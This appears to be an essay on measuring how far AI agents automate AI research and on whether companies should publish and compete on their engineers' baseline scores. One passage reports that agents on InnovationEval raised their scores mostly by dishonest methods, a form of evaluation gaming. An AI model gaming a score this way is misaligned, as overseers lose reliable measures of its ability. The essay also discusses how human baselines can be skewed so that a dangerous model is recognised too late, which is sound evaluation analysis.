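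Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a 2024 model. This is close to a direct test of the "High" threshold in OpenAI's safety framework, which refers to the effect of giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. But it measures preference, and a researcher may prefer a model because it answers at once and can work on ten things in parallel, even though a slower engineer may be better at noticing that an experiment makes no sense.

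### Missing judgement or a lag?

The lag explanation fits how results have changed over time. METR's returning developers took longer with AI in early 2025 but probably took less time with it in the later experiment. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months. Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better on InnovationEval than models from a year earlier would have.

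A rough calculation puts OpenAI's figures on METR's scale. Suppose the two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. With METR's formula for the success curve, the four success rates give these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

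The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's estimate of 131 days for its own tasks. At 2 hours 13 minutes, it is still far below the 12 hours that METR gave Opus 4.6 in February, but the two figures may be based on people who know the code to different degrees. If OpenAI's estimates describe researchers who know the code, the same work would take a contractor between 11 and 40 hours, going by METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors, and there may be no gap at 50% success.

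The 80% horizon hardly changed. Naam estimates that agents reliably complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about 9 minutes at Google. The 16-minute figure comes from a curve fitted to only two success rates per month and is far outside the range they cover, but Naam reached a similar figure from OpenAI's more detailed data. By Naam's calculation, forecasts based on benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 22 months at METR's pace. That lag would be tolerable if the horizon for reliable work were growing that fast, but Naam finds that it is growing much more slowly, so the gap is widening.

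We would expect only the 50% horizon to grow if some tasks of every length require something agents lack. If 30% of a company's tasks of every length depend on knowledge that only its staff have, and agents always fail those tasks, then agents can't succeed more than 70% of the time, even on ten-minute tasks. Their 50% horizon can still grow quickly as they learn to do longer versions of the other tasks. The 25% success rate on serving code and the maintainers' objections to code that had passed its tests both fit this pattern. A change in the work that researchers delegate could also produce this pattern, since people who trust an agent more will give it vaguer instructions.

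Whether agents lack judgement in particular depends on how quickly they get answers from their experiments. On TasteVal, where each participant designs experiments and sees the scores, Jaffe and Sherburn found that the best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). They chose tasks with quick, clear feedback and say this may overstate progress. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested judgement without feedback by asking models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Answers counted as correct if they matched experienced researchers' preferences. Human researchers matched them an estimated 77% of the time and Fable 5 matched them 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. METR's judgement exercises in November gave similarly weak results.

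The shadow evaluation belongs with the second group. Its agents could run an experiment and read the result, but they had no score for judging whether the question was still worth pursuing. The evaluation is the best evidence that tidy tasks leave out something important, because the same agents did nearly all the engineering without help. InnovationEval fits both explanations less well. It had a score, which the agents improved mostly by methods that no honest researcher would use.

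Even a real trend can look fast or slow depending on the measure. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the computing efficiency of the best models on TasteVal had doubled every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. The models' final scores, relative to the experts', doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Models were reaching an expert's result much sooner but not going much further beyond it. The first measure is more relevant to a company that is short of processors, and the second to a company that needs better ideas.

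Agents can speed up research without mastering the whole job, because people can supply the judgement and leave the rest to them. That would explain why METR found progress at Anthropic running at about twice its earlier pace while agents still failed at complete projects. It also fits what OpenAI's researchers said about their latest models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited all the core ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, researchers on the first stage of training said they had developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one said an idea had worked well only after the agent suggested a change. Their colleagues in post-training and safety monitoring still credited every core idea to people.

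## Should AI companies publish and compete on their engineers' scores?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for AI companies to give their own engineers the same AI research tasks and compete on the results, but a few proposals are similar. Chan and colleagues want to test people, AI and mixed teams on the same tasks. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that testers should put much more weight on scoring people and AI as teams. OpenAI has said that companies should have to publicly track their progress towards AI that improves itself. It is unclear whether competing on engineers' scores would be a good idea, and most of the evidence comes from other kinds of ranking.

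### Who gains from a high human score?

A company can push its engineers' results up or down without breaking any rule, because it decides who takes part, how long they have and whether they practise first. Which way it would like to push depends on what it wants to show:

| What the company wants to show | Human score that helps | One way to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Its model is worth buying | Low | Give staff two hours in a busy week |
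| Its model is not yet dangerous | High | Count only the best engineer |
| Its engineers are the best in the industry | High | Pick champions and let them practise |

Suppose a company tests 40 engineers on a task. Their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, so the best of them probably scores about 82. The company's model scores 75. The sales department can truthfully tell a customer that the model outscores about 93% of engineers like these, and the safety department can truthfully tell a regulator that it scores below the best one. The customer and the regulator could form opposite impressions of the model from the same test.

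A contest between companies would partly correct the sales incentive, because a company that let its engineers do badly to make its model look better would see them come last. But it would add to the safety incentive, since both reward a high human score. If a company's three best engineers practise for two weeks and average 90, a model that scores 75 looks further from replacing the staff than before, although neither the model nor the staff's ordinary work has changed. A contest could therefore worsen the more serious problem, since exaggerated advertising mostly costs customers money, while a safety team that compares its model with champions may recognise a dangerous model too late.

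Even as a correction to advertising, the contest would work only if companies had to use their contest scores whenever they compared a model with their engineers. Otherwise, a company could enter its best engineers in the contest and compare its next model with tired volunteers. The reward for winning is also fairly small. A reputation for good engineering helps with recruiting, but rivals could use a public list of top scorers to decide whom to hire, so some companies would rather keep their best people out of the contest.

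Chan and colleagues point out that a trial comparing engineers who use AI with AI agents working alone could be awkward for a company whichever group wins. If the engineers do far better, the company's claims about its agents look weaker. If the agents do better, the public may worry about unemployment or about AI progress that nobody can control. A voluntary contest would probably lose entrants once its results embarrassed a company.

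### The case for testing frontier engineers, and its weak points

The companies' own researchers and engineers are the people to compare AI with, because the safety frameworks are about whether AI can do their work. But a shared task that is new to every company doesn't test their knowledge of their own code, which is much of what makes them hard to replace. It measures general skill, which a model could match well before it could do their jobs.

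These engineers are also rare in public baselines. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens the people it timed to new hires or freelancers. Jaffe and Sherburn narrowed this gap with TasteVal by recruiting 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. Outside testers can evidently find people with the right background without asking their employers.

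TasteVal still had only about three experts per task, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best attempt at each task as the baseline. That is a demanding standard for a model, whose score is an average over six runs, but three people are too few to show how skill varies within a company. People who have left a company may also differ from those who stayed, and only the companies can supply current staff in large numbers.

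Another argument for shared tasks is that they would make companies' claims comparable. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, complain that companies report on the automation of their research voluntarily, sporadically and with their own metrics. For instance, Anthropic reports what share of its research work Claude leads, while OpenAI reports how many days of work its agents do for each day of human work, and nobody can convert one measure into the other.

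Scores wouldn't stay comparable for long if the companies kept the tasks, because engineers could rehearse them and models could train on them. METR had this problem with the NanoGPT speedrun, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed whether it trains its models on that contest. If engineers used their employer's AI during a company contest, the tasks would pass through the employer's systems, and the company might later train on them by accident.

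There is no fixed human ceiling to find, because the best score rises with the number of people tested. This is a problem for another argument supporters could make, that a known ceiling would show when agents had passed it.

Engineers' scores also rise with the quality and quantity of AI they use. At OpenAI in mid-August, the median researcher by agent use was spending more than $600 a day on AI at public prices, and the top tenth spent more than $7,000. If everyone in a contest worked as usual, one engineer could use more than ten times as much AI as another of equal skill. The company with the best model would then have a good chance of winning regardless of which engineers it sent.

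Twenty engineers spending a day on each of five tasks would use 100 working days, which would be only a nuisance for a large company. Privacy is a harder problem. Chan and colleagues warn that publishing salaries as a measure of performance could cause public criticism and uncomfortable relations between colleagues, and publishing test scores would probably do the same. An employee can't easily refuse when a manager asks for volunteers, and the manager may remember a poor score at the next pay review. Engineers should therefore be able to decline without their managers finding out, and managers shouldn't see individual scores. But people who expect to do badly are more likely to decline, which raises the baseline.

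### The rivalry over METR's chart

AI companies have treated METR's time-horizon chart as a contest, though METR didn't set it up as one. In a profile of METR, The Indian Express reports that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores", and that investors study the chart for signs that the AI boom is fading or speeding up.

Few of these readers paid much attention to the error bars. One of the time-horizon paper's main authors wrote in a January post for METR that many people overstate the measurements' precision and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't fully support. The chart was also easy to game. For much of 2025, the best models had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks, all on publicly known topics. A company could have raised its score by training on a few similar problems, perhaps without intending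 to.

There is no public evidence that any company did this, and it is hard to say whether the rivalry changed what companies built. According to METR, horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper came out, doubling every three and a half months, compared with every seven months before. But horizons had been growing exponentially for years before anyone charted them, and companies had strong commercial reasons to build coding agents anyway.

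IFP, a US think tank, claims more broadly that whenever an evaluation becomes widely used, the capability it measures improves. Its example is FrontierMath, a mathematics test. No model scored above 2% when the test appeared in 2024, but scores had risen within months. The example is accurate, but it is weak evidence about the effect of publicity because models were improving at most things during those months.

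A contest in AI research has a more direct effect because the winning entries are themselves advances in AI. According to METR, the speedrun's Muon optimiser was later used in large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Contributors were still inventing methods late in the contest, including a new form of attention, the mechanism that lets a language model relate each word to the others. Frontier engineers already do this work full-time, so a week of competition would add little to what their companies know. But if the organisers published the solutions, every developer could use them, including careless ones.

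The rules on AI tools matter even more. Allowing the tools makes the contest more realistic but riskier to encourage, because companies can then also win by building better research agents, an ability they are supposed to watch for under their own safety frameworks. If the organisers ban the tools, companies can win only by hiring well and practising, which is wasteful but fairly harmless.

### Competitions as evaluations

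Competitions do have some advantages over fixed benchmarks. On a site such as Kaggle, which hosts machine learning contests, everyone attempts a new problem at the same time, so nobody can have studied published solutions beforehand. The organisers hold back the data that decide the final ranking, and the next contest has a different problem. Entrants also want to win, whereas a hired baseliner may give up once they are sure of being paid.

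*AgentDS Technical Report* (Luo, Du et al., 2026) describes a contest of this kind with 17 data science challenges from six industries, such as predicting how long food will keep or detecting insurance fraud. It drew more than 400 registrations, but only 29 teams, with 80 members in total, submitted valid solutions during the ten days in October 2025. Teams could use any AI tools. Luo and colleagues later ran AI systems on the same challenges without human help and calculated where each would have ranked. The best, a data-analysis agent called MorphMind, would have come 9th, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 10th. Even GPT-4o, a 2024 model that wrote one program per challenge and couldn't revise it, would have come 14th.

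It sounds as if the best agents beat about two-thirds of the teams, but the scoring accounts for a good part of this. On each challenge, a team received

score = (n + 1 − r) ÷ n

where n is the number of teams that entered and r is the team's rank. The winner got 1, and a team that skipped the challenge got 0. The overall score was the average across the six industries. A team that won every challenge in one industry and skipped all the others would have scored one-sixth, or 0.167. The median team scored 0.156. The agents attempted everything, so they must have gained several places just by turning up.

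Other conditions favoured the human teams. The agents had ten minutes for each challenge, while the teams had ten days and up to 100 submissions per challenge. The organisers had also designed the challenges so that standard methods would do badly without knowledge of the industry. But the strongest agents used models that didn't exist when the teams were competing.

Eight teams that were free to use AI did better than every agent in the contest, which supports Luo and colleagues' conclusion that people and AI together outperform AI alone. They also conclude that the combination outperforms people alone, but the contest provides no evidence for this because no group worked without AI. To learn from a contest between their engineers, AI companies would have to make every team attempt every task and have some engineers work without AI.

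### Scoring engineers together with their AI

Unaided engineers are becoming hard to find. The essay *Cyborg evals* compares them to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is salvaged from sunken warships for sensitive instruments because modern steel is slightly radioactive. It cites a METR survey in which 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Engineers' reliance on AI could also inflate time horizons. Suppose a task took engineers eight hours in 2024, but engineers who have grown used to AI now need 20 hours without it. A tester who timed the task again would credit any model that solved it with two and a half times as much work as before.

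The essay proposes comparing engineers who use different AI models, rather than looking for unaided engineers. A tester would give one group the current model and a similar group the next one, then compare their results on the same tasks. The difference is what the new model adds in practice. The tester could also compare a model working alone with engineers who use that model. When the two do equally well, people no longer add anything on those tasks. Charting the gap over several years could help forecast when that will happen.

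The history of chess suggests why the second comparison is worth making. According to the essay, computers were better than the best players by 2005, but players working with computers still beat computers alone until 2007. People dispute whether these teams kept any advantage between 2010 and 2017, and after that they had none. Someone who looked only at matches between people and computers would have concluded at least two years too early, and perhaps more than ten, that human players had nothing to add.

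*Cyborg evals* calls such studies relatively easy and cheap, which seems optimistic. They need two groups of skilled engineers for every new model, and companies now release models every few months. The engineers will also have had months to get used to the current model and no time with the next, so the first results would probably understate the improvement. The essay suggests adapting existing tests, including Anthropic's hiring problem, but it found no published scores on them for people working with AI.

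Kulveit and colleagues propose a fuller experiment that begins with software engineering. Participants would fix real problems from open-source projects under one of four conditions: a person alone, AI alone, a person and AI working together in real time, or a person and AI taking turns. They would also take a test without AI before and after, to check whether working with AI had taught them anything. Kulveit and colleagues admit that differences in people's skill with AI could distort the results, so they want to learn to measure that skill first.

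They want such tests because they think benchmarks that pit AI against people encourage developers to build replacements for workers, and that scoring teams of people and AI would encourage developers to build AI that helps workers. Rivalry between companies has little to do with it. But a contest between companies would also need separate scores for the engineers alone, the agent alone, and the two together. Suppose engineers score 50 alone, an agent scores 70 alone, and together they score 78. A year later the engineers still score 50, a new agent scores 85, and together they score 86. The company could announce that its engineers' score had risen from 78 to 86, even though the points they add to the agent's score had fallen from 8 to 1.

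### Reporting acceleration instead

Companies could skip the tests and report how AI is changing their research. OpenAI did so in September, saying it hoped to make public disclosure the norm and encourage shared standards of measurement. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. Pistillo and colleagues report that this figure was 5.7 by November, and that the share of Anthropic's AI research work that Claude led rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August.

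These figures describe real work, require no extra time from the researchers, and are directly relevant to the acceleration thresholds in the safety frameworks. They are also easy to misread, because they mostly measure how much AI a company uses. An agent that gets stuck and keeps running raises OpenAI's figure as much as one that does something useful. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but adds that its available computing power had also grown a lot. Attendance at office hours is more convincing evidence. Several teams used to hold them to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

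None of these figures has a human baseline, so we can't tell from them what the researchers would have achieved without the agents. Shared tasks can provide one, at least for a narrow range of work. In May, METR (2026) described benchmarks as standardised and cheap to rerun with changes, though they may overestimate what models can do in practice. The two kinds of evidence offset some of each other's faults, and there is no good reason to use only one.

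Acceleration figures would not prevent an unhealthy rivalry either. If customers and investors ranked companies by agent working days or by the share of research that AI leads, a company could raise its rank by running more agents in the first case or supervising less in the second. Pistillo and colleagues already expect competition to push companies into handing their research over to AI, including the review of AI work and decisions about what to release, until no person is involved. They want a task force at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set a minimum reporting standard, with companies reporting to the government, through their published safety reports, or both.

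Publishing acceleration figures can be a warning as well as a boast. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a post on the dangers of faster progress at about the same time as the company's figures. Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules. But an investor could read the same figures as a reason to buy shares.

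### A baseline without a league table

Companies should publish their engineers' scores, but ranking the companies would add little besides rivalry. Nearly all the benefits come from knowing how well frontier engineers perform, and it hardly matters which company employs the best ones. A ranking might make people try harder, but an organiser can get the same effect by paying bonuses to individuals, as METR did for its HCAST tasks.

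A ranking also needs far more people than a baseline does. Suppose two companies each test 20 engineers, and scores within each company have a standard deviation of 10. If one company's true average is 3 points higher, the other will still score higher about 17% of the time. If the true difference is 1 point, this happens 38% of the time. Leading companies hire from much the same pool, so small differences are likely, and a ranking of five companies could change every year through luck alone. Combining the five samples, with 100 engineers in total, would give an overall average accurate to within about 2 points, which is precise enough to compare with a model's score.

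An outside body should run the test and write the tasks, so that no company can practise on them. TasteVal suggests that this is practical. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that each task took about 30 hours to design and build, and people and AI systems then tried to break it before the real test. The organiser could write new tasks for each round, and could keep the engineers' solutions private to avoid spreading new methods.

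METR is an obvious candidate, but it isn't fully independent of the companies. It has carried out trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it free access to models. According to The Indian Express, METR takes no money from the major AI companies and relies mainly on philanthropy, but a company can still withdraw free access after a result it dislikes. A body would be harder to pressure if it had several funders, none of them essential, and a written right to test staff for a fixed number of years.

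The organiser should draw names at random from each company's list of research engineers, so that companies can't enter only their best. It should also publish how many people declined. If 40 engineers are invited and 20 accept, readers will know that the baseline may be too high. The organiser should then assign participants at random to work with or without AI. Everyone in the AI group should use the same model with the same spending limit, or the richest company's engineers will have an advantage unrelated to their skill.

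Before anyone starts, the organiser should publish the time limit, the scoring method, the number of attempts and the date the results will appear. The companies would have to agree to publication whatever the outcome, or weak results would tend to go unpublished.

The organiser would then publish the full distribution of scores, pooled across all the companies. Chan and colleagues suggest similar industry-wide totals for some of their more sensitive measures. With 100 people in the pool, nobody could work out a colleague's score, and journalists couldn't name a winning company. Each company could still see how its own staff did as a group, which it needs for a safety threshold that refers to its own researchers.

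A full distribution would also let a company apply different standards to different claims. If scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, a quarter of engineers score below about 53 and a tenth score above about 73. A cautious company could begin preparing stronger safeguards when its model reached 53, and wait until the model passed 73 before advertising it as better than most engineers.
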